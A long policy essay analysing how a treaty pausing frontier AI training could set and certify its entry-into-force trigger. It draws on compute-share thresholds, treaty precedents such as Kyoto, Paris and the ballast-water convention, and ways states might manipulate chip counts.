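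An implicit veto has some diplomatic advantages. No government has to accept a clause that singles it out, and a country that builds many data centres after the negotiations becomes indispensable without an amendment. But whether a country has this veto depends on an estimate of its share. Epoch AI's count of chips by location gives China about 10 percent, so on that count a threshold requires China only if it is above 90 percent. A threshold of 88 percent would not require China on that count, although it would on the other. This is a good reason to name China even where the percentage is supposed to require it.

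### Five coalitions under four rules

The next table applies four possible triggers to five coalitions, using the shares of 75, 15 and 10 percent. It also needs some invented figures:

- The sixty states with little compute have 1 percent of the world total and make no advanced chips.
- Taiwan makes 90 percent of advanced chips, China 2 percent, and South Korea, Japan and the United States the other 8. Taiwan's production counts once inspectors are working in its factories, but Taiwan does not count as a state.
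- Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together have 4 percent of the world's compute.
- The absent state with large clusters has 3 percent and makes no chips.

A coalition counts as safe if export controls and inspections are already working and no more than 2 percent of compute is outside the coalition, split among many owners. This rough limit comes from the discussion of outside compute. None of the five coalitions meets it, so the table includes a sixth. That coalition has eighteen states, including the United States, China and the chip suppliers, and Taiwan's factories are under inspection. The 1.5 percent of compute outside it is scattered across the rest of the world.

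| Coalition | Compute outside | 50 states | 75% of compute | United States and China | Both, plus 95% of compute, 90% of chips and 20 states | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty states with little compute | 99% | Starts | No | No | No | No |
| Everyone but China | 15% | Starts | Starts | No | No | No |
| The United States and China alone | 10% | No | Starts | Starts | No | No |
| Those two plus the chip-making states | 6% | No | Starts | Starts | No | No |
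| Everyone but one state with large clusters | 3% | Starts | Starts | Starts | Starts | No |
| Eighteen states with nearly all compute | 1.5% | No | Starts | Starts | No | Yes |

The rule of 50 states does worst because it starts three unsafe pauses, including one that leaves out nearly all the world's AI compute, and blocks the only safe one. The 75 percent rule starts four unsafe pauses. With these shares, the United States would satisfy that rule alone, so its ratification would oblige it to pause while every other country continued.

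Requiring the United States and China to join avoids the worst cases, but the pause could then start while chip suppliers are still free to equip a third competitor. If the suppliers must join too, those outside the pause still have 6 percent of the world's compute, or 1.2 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. If those chips are scattered and their owners can't buy more, leaving those owners out is much less dangerous than leaving China out, and some governments might accept it for a short pause.

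The combined rule makes only two mistakes, but one is serious. It starts a pause while one government outside the coalition has 3 percent of the world's compute. That is 600,000 chips, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 24 days at the speed assumed earlier. A threshold of 95 percent is therefore too low for this coalition. If that government had 6 percent, the rule would correctly keep the pause from starting.

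Raising the threshold to 98 percent would fix this, since the coalition has only 97 percent. The condition could instead limit how much compute any single outsider may have, which would also distinguish a state with 600,000 chips from thirty states with 20,000 each. Either change would let the absent state block the pause until it joins or gives up its chips, but only while the pause would be unsafe.

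The other mistake is easier to fix because the eighteen states satisfy every part of the combined rule except the minimum of twenty ratifications, and any two of about 175 other countries could supply the missing ones.

### What each extra condition costs

Adding a required condition can never make a pause start earlier. It removes one way the treaty could fail its members, but creates another way to block it. How large an obstacle the condition creates depends on who can satisfy it. Being two ratifications short is a small obstacle if almost any country can provide them, while being short of the required chip production is a large one if only Taiwan can make up the difference.

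The chance that all the conditions will be met also depends on how much they overlap. Suppose each of four conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that all four will hold is only 41 percent. If the same few ratifications would satisfy all of them, the chance could be close to 80 percent. Adding conditions that depend on the same states therefore lowers the chance of activation less than a reader of the treaty might expect.

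Drafters can test each condition by looking for an unsafe coalition that satisfies all the others. If there is none, they can usually drop the condition. In the combined rule, naming the United States and China protects the other countries if the shares in the table are wrong. On those shares, naming them seems to fail the test, because the 95 percent threshold already requires both countries, and so it gives neither a new veto. But the lowest estimate of China's share, which leaves out smuggled chips, is about 5.5 percent, and if the share were below 5 percent, the other countries could meet the threshold without China.

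The chip-production condition is more clearly worth including. Without it, a coalition with 97 percent of compute could start a pause while Taiwan's factories went on supplying the remaining countries. The minimum of twenty states mainly adds legitimacy. The equivalent condition in the Hong Kong Convention had little effect in the end, because the convention had passed its minimum of 15 states by September 2021 but took almost two more years to meet its other conditions.

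Combining conditions also adds measurement work, because each percentage needs a definition, a source of figures and some way to settle disagreements. Even an agreed formula can fail to serve its purpose. In 2021 the IMO still ranked China third in recycling capacity, two years after China had stopped importing foreign ships, because the formula for the recycling condition used the best year of the past ten. If China had ratified, yards that were closed to most of the world's ships could have counted toward the condition. An AI treaty that used past chip production in the same way could give a country credit for factories that it had since shut or converted.

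A treaty can add a final human check to guard against bad figures. The constitution of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization could enter into force only after at least eighty states had ratified it, consulted one another, and notified the depositary that they agreed it should. A similar clause would let Arden and the other parties review the latest evidence before they stopped training. It would also let a government win praise for ratifying and then withhold its consent. If the pause needs a particular state's confirmation, that state can block it either by not ratifying or by not confirming.

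### Different thresholds for different duties

A demanding condition does less harm if it applies only to the pause, while disclosure starts at a lower threshold. In the ten-state example with exposure to outsiders, the pause leaves its members better off only if at least six states join. Now suppose that a state loses 0.2 by disclosing, that every state gains 0.1 from each state that discloses, and that a member loses 0.01 for each state that keeps its data secret. With k members, each gets 0.1k − 0.2 − 0.01(10 − k), or 0.11k − 0.3, which is positive if there are at least three members. These numbers are invented, but a less burdensome and less dangerous duty will generally have a lower safe threshold.

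A pause treaty could have three stages:

| Duty | Condition for starting it |
|---|---|
| Declare data centres and large holdings of chips | Twenty to thirty states |
| Admit inspectors, open chip makers' sales records and restrict chip sales to outsiders | The United States, China and the main chip suppliers |
| Stop large training runs | All of these, very little compute outside, a minimum number of states, and inspections already working |

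Much of the pause's safety comes from the middle stage, when members begin to cut off outsiders and test the inspectors before anyone has to rely on them. The condition for starting this stage has to require that the main chip suppliers have joined, because restrictions on chip sales achieve little without them.

The Food Aid Convention of 1999 is a precedent for making one agreement depend on another. It could start on its planned date only if governments with at least 75 percent of the promised aid had joined and the Grains Trade Convention of 1995 was in force. The duty to pause could likewise depend on an inspection agreement being in force. Inspectors would also need to have visited specified sites, because an agreement can be in force while its inspectorate has no staff or access.

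Disclosure could make hostile rivals race harder, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Arden might also worry that a public list of its data centres would help saboteurs. The first declarations could therefore go to a small group of inspectors, with only national totals made public. This would reduce the risk of sabotage more than the risk of racing, because rivals would still learn roughly who was ahead.

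Governments might also stop at the first stage. A disclosure treaty would let them claim progress on AI safety, as signatories of the Council of Europe's convention already can, and they might then feel less pressure to accept a pause. If each stage needs a new ratification, the treaty loses much of the benefit of a conditional promise, because every government has to decide again when the sacrifice is close. If one ratification covers every stage, the later duties start automatically, but governments that would have agreed only to disclose their chips may not join.

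A reasonable compromise is to let any state join for disclosure alone, while asking the United States, China and the main suppliers to accept all three stages when they ratify. Only states that have accepted the pause should count towards its trigger. Otherwise, forty states with 98 percent of the world's compute might appear to satisfy the trigger when only ten of them had agreed to pause.

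## Who decides that the threshold has been met, and against which baseline?

If the pause takes effect once the ratifying states hold a set share of AI compute, someone must have the power to declare that they have reached it. Checking this also requires a baseline, which is a table of each country's share. The treaty can freeze the baseline by fixing its date, or let it move by using current figures at each check. Two climate treaties froze their baselines, while a shipping treaty used a moving baseline.

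| Treaty | Participation required | Figures used | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | Emissions in 1990, from a fixed table | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | Latest figures that governments had communicated by the day of adoption | December 2015 | November 2016 |
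| Ballast Water Management Convention | 30 states with 35% of world merchant tonnage | The current fleet | 2004 | September 2017 |

### Kyoto and Paris: frozen tables

*Adoption of the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 1997), the record of the conference that adopted the protocol, includes a table of the 1990 emissions of 34 industrialised parties. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent of the total and Russia for 17.4 percent. The table leaves out emissions from forestry and changes in land use because governments had reported them in different ways. The conference settled this method before anyone ratified, so nobody could reopen it when the ratifying parties' share came close to the 55 percent threshold.

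More than 55 parties had joined by the end of May 2002. By July 2003, those listed in the table accounted for about 44 percent of its emissions, and only the United States or Russia was large enough to make up the shortfall. The United States had signed but never ratified. When Russia ratified in November 2004, it declared that the protocol could take effect "only if the Russian Federation ratifies it", according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. American ratification would also have been enough. The protocol entered into force ninety days after Russia ratified, on 16 February 2005. Because the table was frozen, Russia could calculate its veto years in advance, from figures that were 14 years old when it ratified.

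The table also left out Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovenia, because it covered only countries that had submitted their first national report by the day of adoption. All three ratified before Russia, but UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005) lists no percentage for them. Their omission did not change the outcome. Even if the table had included Ukraine, its ratification would have made Russia's unnecessary only if Ukraine had emitted about 3.2 billion tonnes in 1990, more than the 2.4 billion that Russia emitted.

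A similar gap in a table of AI compute could be dangerous. Suppose the reporting countries have 100 units of compute and a country that refuses to report has 10. If countries with 95 of the reported units ratify, their share in the table is 95 percent, but their true share is about 86 percent. This is another reason to take the world total from chip makers' sales records.

The Paris Agreement used a later table and covered the whole world. The table's figures were the latest that each government had communicated by 12 December 2015, but they came from different years. UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* (2015) lists emissions from 2000 for Algeria, 2010 for Argentina and 2011 for Andorra. The agreement entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption, so the figures were not much older by then.

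Comparing figures from different years causes modest errors for emissions, because most countries' shares change slowly. But AI compute grows so fast that if Arden and a neighbour always had equal amounts, and Arden's figure was a year older, Arden would appear to have less than half as much as its neighbour.

### Ballast water: a moving total

The Ballast Water Management Convention aims to stop ships from spreading invasive species in the water they carry for balance. To take effect, it needed parties with 35 percent of the world fleet's tonnage, and it was very close to that threshold for several years, according to Seatrade Maritime's *IMO ballast water convention to come into force in 2017* (2016). New ratifications in 2015 and 2016 brought it almost to 35 percent, but the tonnage it needed kept changing as the world's fleet changed. On 7 September 2016, it had 51 parties with 34.87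 percent. Finland joined the next day, and IMO (2016) announced that the parties now had 35.1441 percent, which started a twelve-month waiting period.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. Finland had 0.14 percent of world tonnage, according to Splash247's *Finland signs Ballast Water Management Convention, will enter into force in 2017* (2016), and adding this to 34.87 percent gives 35.01 percent. Most likely, the IMO had updated its tonnage figures. If so, the other 51 parties had almost exactly 35 percent on the new figures, and whether Finland was needed to reach 35 percent depends on how its 0.14 percent was rounded.

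Nobody had much reason to dispute this discrepancy, since a mistake would at worst have made shipowners install water treatment equipment a little early. With an AI pause, a government that regretted ratifying could use a similar discrepancy to argue that the pause had never legally begun.

### What a two-year-old table of AI compute would get wrong

Suppose negotiators fix the table when the treaty opens for signature and the world has 100 units of AI compute. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach 676 units after two years, and the table will cover only 15 percent of them. If the stock doubles each year instead, the table will cover 25 percent after two years. The next table assumes the faster growth rate, uses invented shares of new chips, and ignores chips that wear out.

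| | Share in the frozen table | Share of new chips | True share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 72% | 72.4% |
| China | 15% | 10% | 10.7% |
| One Gulf state | 2% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Everyone else | 8% | 8% | 8.0% |

If every country but the Gulf state ratifies, the frozen table gives the coalition 98 percent of the world's compute, so a 95 percent trigger starts the pause even though the coalition's true share is about 91 percent. If the original 100 units were 20 million H100-equivalents, the Gulf state has gone from 400,000 to about 12 million. A seven-year-old table, as Kyoto's was, would be useless because, with compute doubling every year, it would cover less than 1 percent of the world's total.

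A frozen table can also let a country keep a veto after its share has fallen too low to justify one. Under the table, a threshold of 88 percent could not be met without China, but on the true shares the other countries would have 89 percent between them. This would not matter if the treaty named China as a required participant, but the same kind of error could give a smaller country a veto it should no longer have.

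Current figures are therefore necessary, although they are easier to dispute. Negotiators can reduce the disputes by freezing the method instead of the numbers. An annex would state which chips count, how to convert them to H100-equivalents and how to treat missing data. Each check would then use the chips that existed on one recent date, the same for every country. A delivery the following week could not alter that check, only the next one. (Whether the required percentage should also change on a schedule is a separate question.)

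A drawback of this approach is that a government could no longer calculate years ahead, as Russia could, whether its ratification would be decisive. In experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, cooperation collapsed when participants were uncertain where the threshold lay. Quarterly provisional counts, starting at signature, would limit that uncertainty and expose disagreements about method before anyone's duty to pause depended on them.

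### What may a depositary decide?

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives the depositary mostly clerical work. The depositary keeps the original text, receives ratifications, checks that they are in proper form and tells governments when the required number has arrived. It must do this impartially, and if a state disputes how it has done so, it has to refer the question to the signatory and contracting states or, where appropriate, to the competent body of an international organisation. These duties don't include ruling on whether a coalition has 94 or 96 percent of the world's AI compute.

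The Montreal Protocol's entry into force depended on "estimated global consumption", which its text did not define. According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General announced entry into force only after obtaining confirmation, based on information from the parties, that the ratifications exceeded the required figure. The confirmation came before the planned starting date, so the missing definition caused no delay. It might have caused a long delay if a large producer had been hiding its output.

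The Secretary-General is also unwilling to decide which territories are states. When a treaty is open to "all States", he follows the practice of the General Assembly and asks its opinion if necessary. An AI treaty should therefore not leave him to decide whether a ratification by Taiwan counts. If the trigger instead requires inspectors to be working in Taiwan's chip factories, someone else can certify that.

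The Secretary-General doesn't accept every treaty as depositary. The handbook discourages drafters from adding duties inconsistent with the role, and it suggests that some restricted treaties need a party or a treaty body as depositary because the depositary's work is closely tied to their substance. If a pause treaty gave him the job of counting chips, he might well refuse.

A treaty whose start depends on a judgement can specify who makes it. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology could start only after at least 24 states, including its host, had satisfied themselves that it had enough money and had notified the depositary. A 1984 protocol on monitoring air pollution in Europe needed no new judgement because it used the UN's scale of assessments, which sets the share of the UN's budget that each member pays. The protocol could take effect only after at least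 19 states and organisations, with combined shares of more than 40 percent, had joined. Governments have no comparable official table for AI compute.

### Choosing a certifying body

The Secretary-General should be the depositary of a pause treaty, but another body should certify the compute threshold. There are at least four candidates.

A technical secretariat is the most natural choice, since its staff could spend years improving the same count. The IMO did this work for the ballast-water convention, and a Preparatory Commission like the one for the nuclear test ban could do it for AI before the pause begins. But the secretariat would be new, and the United States and China might each suspect it of favouring the other. It would also depend on both countries for money and much of its information.

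AI security institutes have technical staff and links with governments, but they specialise in testing models, which does little to prepare them for tracing serial numbers through resellers. Their international network also began in 2024 without China. Individual institutes could lend experts to the secretariat, but the network would add little.

Joint certification by the United States and China would give the two governments the most confidence in the result. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence and law enforcement agencies to help locate chips, using supply-chain tracking, power consumption, whistleblowers and other evidence. They also want each government to be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. Each could draw on secret sources without revealing them to the other. But Arden would have to stop training because of evidence it could not see. Either government could also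 ratify, take credit for doing so, and then decline to certify.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had three governments as joint depositaries, is a loose precedent. According to the handbook, negotiators used joint depositaries during the Cold War when they wanted every country to join but could not acknowledge certain governments. The Secretary-General refuses to share the role because sharing it duplicates work and the depositaries may follow different practices. If two governments were jointly responsible for certifying an AI threshold, they could also disagree about the facts.

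An independent panel could hear such disagreements publicly. For example, the United States and China could each nominate two members, and the other ratifying states could jointly nominate three. The panel would be too small to do the counting itself, but it would be useful for refereeing disputes over a secretariat's count. However, members may vote as the governments that nominated them wish.

The panel should vote on particular objections, not on whether the pause should begin. An objection would succeed if three of the seven members found the evidence credible, so two American or two Chinese nominees could not block the pause without persuading at least one other member. This rule is cautious about starting the pause, since an objection could succeed even if four members thought it mistaken. That seems right if a false start would leave early signers exposed.

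### A possible timetable

A certification could run as follows, counting from the last day of a quarter, when everyone's holdings are recorded:

1. By day 20, each ratifying state declares its chips by serial number, site and owner. Chip makers report their sales by buyer.
2. By day 40, the secretariat applies the method in the annex and publishes national totals, its estimate of the chips outside the pause and a margin of error. Only inspectors and the panel see the list of sites.
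3. By day 60, any ratifying state may object, but it has to identify the chips in question and supply evidence. An objection that could not change the result is dismissed.
4. By day 80, inspectors check the disputed chips where they can, and the panel votes on what remains.
5. On day 90, the secretariat issues or refuses the certificate, and the depositary informs every government.
6. The pause begins on day 150 if the secretariat has issued the certificate.

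When the certifiers disagree about some chips, those chips should by default count as outside the pause. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents and the treaty allows up to 2 percent, or 1 million, to be outside. The secretariat estimates that 700,000 are outside and adds 200,000 for error, including a cautious allowance for smuggling. The total of 900,000 is below the limit, so the pause can start.

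China then objects that 150,000 chips declared by Arden's neighbour have disappeared, and produces shipping records. Three panel members find these credible. With the missing chips the total rises to 1.05 million, so the secretariat must refuse the certificate. If inspectors find 80,000 of the chips in a warehouse before the deadline, the total falls to 970,000 and the pause can go ahead. China's objection can delay the pause only to the extent that its evidence holds up. (The neighbour may have made a false declaration or merely kept poor records; the count treats both the same way.)

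The United States or China might still refuse to be bound by a count that it disputed. Negotiators could offer each of them one postponement of ninety days, after which a new count would be binding. This is much less harmful than a permanent veto, but a government could use the ninety days to finish a large training run.

The legal condition should be the certificate, rather than the share of compute it describes. When a treaty already in force provisionally takes full effect, the United Nations registers this on the date the conditions were fulfilled. That date is easy to establish for a ratification, which has a date of deposit, but the exact day a coalition passed 98 percent of compute may never be known. If the share were the condition, a later recount could mean that the pause had legally begun a month before anyone stopped training, or had never begun. A dated certificate avoids both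 problems, as long as the treaty provides that later corrections do not cancel it.

The count could be out of date by the time the pause starts, because at 2.6-fold growth a year the world's stock of chips would increase by almost half in between. Restrictions on sales to outsiders should be in force by then, so most of the new chips should go to members. As a safeguard, chip makers could report again on day 140, and the secretariat could postpone the start if new deliveries had pushed outsiders over the limit.

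The treaty also needs a procedure for when the secretariat or panel misses its deadline. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 dealt with a related problem. If the conditions for its entry into force were not met by 1 September 2002, the Secretary-General was to call a meeting of the governments that had ratified it or promised to apply it provisionally, and they could put all or part of it into force among themselves. A similar meeting could replace a deadlocked panel or order a new count. The meeting should not be able to start the pause by majority vote, because the majority might be countries with few chips and little to lose.

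Even an accurate certificate would show only that states with enough of the world's compute had promised to pause. Arden's chips would count as soon as it ratified and declared them, even if its government secretly planned to keep training. The Paris trigger likewise counted a country's emissions once it ratified, whether or not it later reduced them. Inspectors must find out whether Arden has stopped, and they need access to its data centres from the first day of the pause to do so.

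## How could states manipulate the trigger?

A government might manipulate the trigger to start the pause early, so that its rivals have to stop while some of its own computing capacity, or an ally's, stays outside the pause. This would endanger the states that joined in good faith. A government might also try to keep the pause from starting while taking credit for supporting it, which would waste those states' effort but leave them no more exposed than before.

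### Moving capacity to a country outside the treaty

Many merchant ships are registered outside their owners' countries. At the start of 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had registered about 45 percent of the world's cargo-carrying capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), while companies in Greece, China and Japan owned the most capacity. Greece ranked first in ownership, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag. Most of the leading registries are open ones, which accept foreign-owned ships and require very little connection to the country.

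The shipping treaties discussed earlier count tonnage by flag, so when Liberia joined the Hong Kong Convention, its whole register counted, whoever owned the ships. This is reasonable because the flag state must enforce the rules on its ships, but an owner who dislikes a rule can change flags. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* notes that "flag-hopping" surged as sanctions and regulations tightened. The IMO is working on non-mandatory registration guidelines, partly to deal with fraud, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025*.

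AI chips are harder to move than a ship's registration, but their owners have responded to rules in a similar way. When the United States restricted chip sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips but apparently could still rent them in neighbouring countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Data centres with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

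A company may not have to move its existing chips. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows by a tenth in about five weeks. Suppose a coalition has 91 percent of the stock and would normally receive 91 percent of the new chips. If companies diverted a third of all new chips from the coalition to countries outside the treaty, the coalition's share would fall to 88 percent in those five weeks.

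### Three points leave a 91 percent coalition

Suppose the pause takes effect only if members hold at least 90 percent of the world's compute, and they hold 91 of 100 units. Before the certifying body counts the units, a company from Arden moves 3 of them to a country outside the treaty but still owns them.

| How the treaty counts chips | Members' share after the move | Does the pause start? |
|---|---|---|
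| Frozen table from before the move | 91% | Yes |
| Current location | 88% | No |
| Current ultimate owner | 91% | Yes |
| Current host and owner, both of which must be members | 88% | No |

If the table is frozen, moving the chips can't stop the pause, but the pause starts with 12 units outside the members' territory instead of 9. If 100 units equal 20 million H100-equivalents, the company has 600,000 H100-equivalents abroad, enough to train a frontier model. Arden gains if it secretly approved the move. The host country also gains, because it could seize the chips.

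If the treaty counts chips by their current location, the pause doesn't start, so the company has blocked an agreement that its own government ratified. Other governments would find it hard to tell whether Arden's government is furious or encouraged the company while publicly regretting the result.

The ultimate-owner rule is accurate if Arden can and will make the company shut down its foreign site. It fails if the host takes over the site, as in the earlier Gulf data centre example. Even under this rule, the company could block the pause by selling the chips to a local buyer, which would lower the count to 88 percent.

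Requiring both host and owner to be members is the safest of these rules because moving chips out can never help to start the pause. Its drawback is that either a move or a sale can block the pause. Members could fix this by persuading the host to join. If the host had 2 units of its own, its ratification would bring the total to 93. But a country that earns money by hosting chips outside the treaty would want compensation for giving up that business.

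A better remedy is to stop the chips from leaving. From the day it ratifies, each member could require a licence for any transfer of AI chips to a non-party, including transfers within a single company. Chip sellers would lose business before anyone knew whether the pause would start, so governments might accept the requirement only between the opening of a count and the start of the pause, a period of 150 days in the timetable suggested earlier. A company that expected the count could still move its chips before it opened.

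The transfer rule should also continue during the pause, because otherwise the company could move its chips once the pause starts. MIRI warns that members might secretly collaborate with countries outside the agreement and move their research to unmonitored places.

### Finding the ultimate owner

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses a similar ownership test. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that rents significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is based in China or certain other countries. ChinaTalk puts the threshold for significant computing power at roughly 760 H100s.

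The test applies to the customer rather than the owner of the chips, but it gives some idea of the paperwork involved. Sellers must find out how a data centre checks who directly or indirectly owns its customers, and keep records of the answers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before going ahead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre also needs permission if it later starts renting installed chips to a restricted company. A pause treaty would similarly need ownership checks after the count, because a company can change hands before the pause starts.

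Shell companies are the main weakness of any such test. In the C4ADS investigation described earlier, opaque ownership was the largest category of chip acquisitions, according to Tom's Hardware. Arden's company could "sell" its 3 units to a foreign shell that it secretly controls. On paper the members would then have 88 percent, and Arden would have blocked the pause without giving up any chips. A non-party could also set up a shell in a member state so that its chips counted as a member's, which would help start a pause that did not bind the chips' real owner. If the test also required the host to be a member, the non-party could do this only with chips on members' territory, where inspectors can find them.

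States could also exploit unclear definitions. In 2023 the United States banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. Its export-control agency now maintains that this already covered chips whose computing power a Chinese company rents, an interpretation that is likely to surprise many companies, according to National Law Review. A treaty should state how it treats leases, trusts and joint ventures before anyone has a stake in whether the answer triggers a pause.

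### False declarations

Hiding chips can start a pause or prevent one, depending on where the world total comes from. Suppose a coalition has 88 of the world's 100 units and an outsider hides 3 of the other 12. If the certifying body counts only the chips it can see, it finds that the coalition has 88 of 97, or 90.7 percent, so the pause starts and the outsider's rivals have to stop. A member of a coalition that really has 91 units could also hide 3. The visible count would again be 88 of 97, and the pause would start while the member had a secret reserve.

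Taking the world total from chip makers' records defeats both tricks, because the count becomes 88 of 100 and the pause does not start. But a member that wants to obstruct the pause can now do so by leaving some of its own chips off its declaration. Refusing to count the rest of its chips as a punishment would help it block the pause. The penalty should instead be something like a fine or the loss of access to new chips. At a congressional hearing on export controls, a US enforcement official suggested penalties starting at four times the value of an unlawful transaction, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*.

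A government can also exaggerate how much compute a rival has. If the members hold 91 of 100 units and one of them persuades the certifying body that an outsider has 3 uncounted units, the members' share falls to 91 of 103, or 88.3 percent. The claim would be hard to disprove. ChinaTalk calls the size of China's compute "unknowable for any tight ranges", and a government could choose a figure near the top of a published range without obviously lying. Requiring objectors to identify particular chips, as the earlier timetable does, prevents them from using a general suspicion to block the pause. But an objection based on a correct suspicion may also fail if the evidence is secret.

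Finally, a member can declare chips that it no longer has. In a similar case involving export papers, prosecutors in late September 2026 charged the owner of a Californian company with smuggling more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China while claiming it was for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an order of 27 servers with H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged co-conspirator later wrote that all 27 had gone on to China. If Malaysia belonged to a coalition and China did not, a count based on the shipping papers would include servers in the coalition's total that were allegedly in China.

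The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announces charges against three other people in a separate case. Prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The shipments they specifically describe as diverted to China, over a few weeks in 2025, were worth at least $510 million. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026) warns against confusing the two figures. Prosecutors have not proved their allegations in either case.

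These cases are small compared with a 90 percent trigger. At the price of the 27-server order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers with eight chips each, or about 8,500 H100s. That is 0.04 percent of a stock of 20 million. The undetected total could matter, however, because Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was about 3 percent of the world's stock, as much as Arden's company moved in the example.

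The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model for declarations. Each party has to declare the chemical weapons it owns, those located under its jurisdiction, and any it has transferred or received since 1946, according to the United Nations handbook. An AI treaty could similarly require Arden to declare the chips its companies own anywhere, every chip on its territory, and all transfers since a fixed date. Two governments would then declare the same foreign-owned chip, and inspectors could use any mismatch to decide where to look. This doubles the paperwork, and it doesn't help if both governments are lying or one of them is outside the treaty.

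Inspectors also need to test chips, not just look at labels. Diario TI reports that the defendants in the $510 million case allegedly used replica servers to deceive inspectors. Running a test calculation on a random sample of chips would expose empty boxes, but it requires more access and staff. A congresswoman said at the hearing on chip smuggling that the American export-control agency had only 11 officers checking end users overseas. MIRI's draft would add inspections within 24 hours when there are credible concerns. It would also offer protection and asylum to whistleblowers, who may be the best source on chips that appear in no record.

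### Building up before the count

A state can gain weight by acquiring chips shortly before the baseline date. Suppose an outsider has 9 of 100 units, everyone else has joined, and the threshold is 90 percent. The outsider can't stop the pause with its current holdings, but if it buys just over 1.1 newly made units, the members' share falls below 90 percent and the outsider can block the pause. With a total stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and the prices in the earlier sales example, this would cost about $3.6 billion. The net cost would be lower because the outsider could also use the chips.

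Starting a pause early in this way is much more expensive. A coalition with 88 of 100 units would have to add 20 new units to reach 90 percent, since 108 is 90 percent of 120. That would cost about $64 billion at the same prices. Buying existing chips from outsiders would take only 2 units, but then the members really would have the chips. They could resell them afterwards and, with a frozen table, keep the credit, so the table would need a ban on later sales to outsiders.

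Governments have bargained over base years before. Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol let some countries raise their 1986 figures by adding production from factories already under construction or contracted for, which suited the Soviet Union. The Kyoto Protocol measured most countries' cuts from 1990, but let some countries moving to a market economy use other years. Poland used 1988 and Hungary the average of 1985 to 1987, before their emissions fell sharply. These concessions affected national limits rather than a trigger, but governments negotiating over AI could similarly argue, for example, that they should get credit for chips they have ordered.

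A trigger should count only chips that are currently installed. This makes a temporary build-up less useful, because a state has to keep the chips until the count. But if states know the count will be on the last day of a quarter, they can rearrange their holdings for that day. The certifying body could instead pick a random date from the quarter that has just ended. Governments and chip makers would then have to keep daily records, which would be a significant burden for small countries but a modest one for large cloud companies.

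### Ratifications that add little or no restraint

If the trigger only counts how many states have ratified, a country that wants its rivals bound could help meet it by offering aid to states without AI chips in return for their ratifications. To guard against this, an AI treaty could count only states with, say, at least 1,000 advanced chips. Similarly, according to the United Nations handbook, the 1984 protocol on monitoring European air pollution counted only ratifications from within its geographical area, so those of the United States and Canada did not help bring it into force.

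That would exclude most poor countries and weaken the pause's legitimacy. Legitimacy was the main reason to have a minimum number of states. The exclusion also seems unnecessary if the treaty separately requires the leading countries and nearly all the world's compute, since recruited states can't supply either. It would be enough to require each state to declare its chips before its ratification counts, even if it declares that it has none.

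Reservations are more dangerous. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or modify some of its obligations. Arden might ratify but exclude its military data centres. If all its chips still counted towards the threshold, the pause could start while Arden's armed forces kept training models. The Rome Statute and the Montreal Protocol both prohibit reservations, and a pause treaty should prohibit them for the duty to stop training.

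If a treaty prohibits reservations, a government might call its reservation a "declaration". The Secretary-General makes a preliminary assessment of such statements and may ask the government what it means. If the government formally confirms that its statement is not a reservation, it cannot later rely on the statement as one. According to the handbook, reservations help some states join treaties they would otherwise reject, so a ban may keep out a country whose military insists on an exemption. If negotiators decide that they need that country and accept its exemption, they should count the exempt chips as outside the pause.

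Territorial exclusions can have the same effect. A treaty normally applies to a state's whole territory, but Denmark excluded Greenland and the Faroe Islands when it ratified the Rome Statute, and New Zealand has excluded Tokelau from a protocol on migrant smuggling. China sometimes specifies separately whether a treaty applies to Hong Kong, which could matter a great deal because about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were reportedly waiting there in 2026. According to the handbook, a clause extending a treaty to all of a state's territories is superfluous, but it would be worth including in an AI pause. The clause might delay ratification by a state that needs the consent of a self-governing territory. Negotiators could avoid that delay by letting the state ratify at once but counting the territory's chips as outside the treaty.

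### Counting a bloc twice

Treaties routinely include a clause that prevents the European Union's ratification from being counted on top of its members', and adding one has almost no drawbacks. In the Kyoto and Montreal protocols and the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, a regional organisation's ratification "shall not be counted as additional" to those of its member states.

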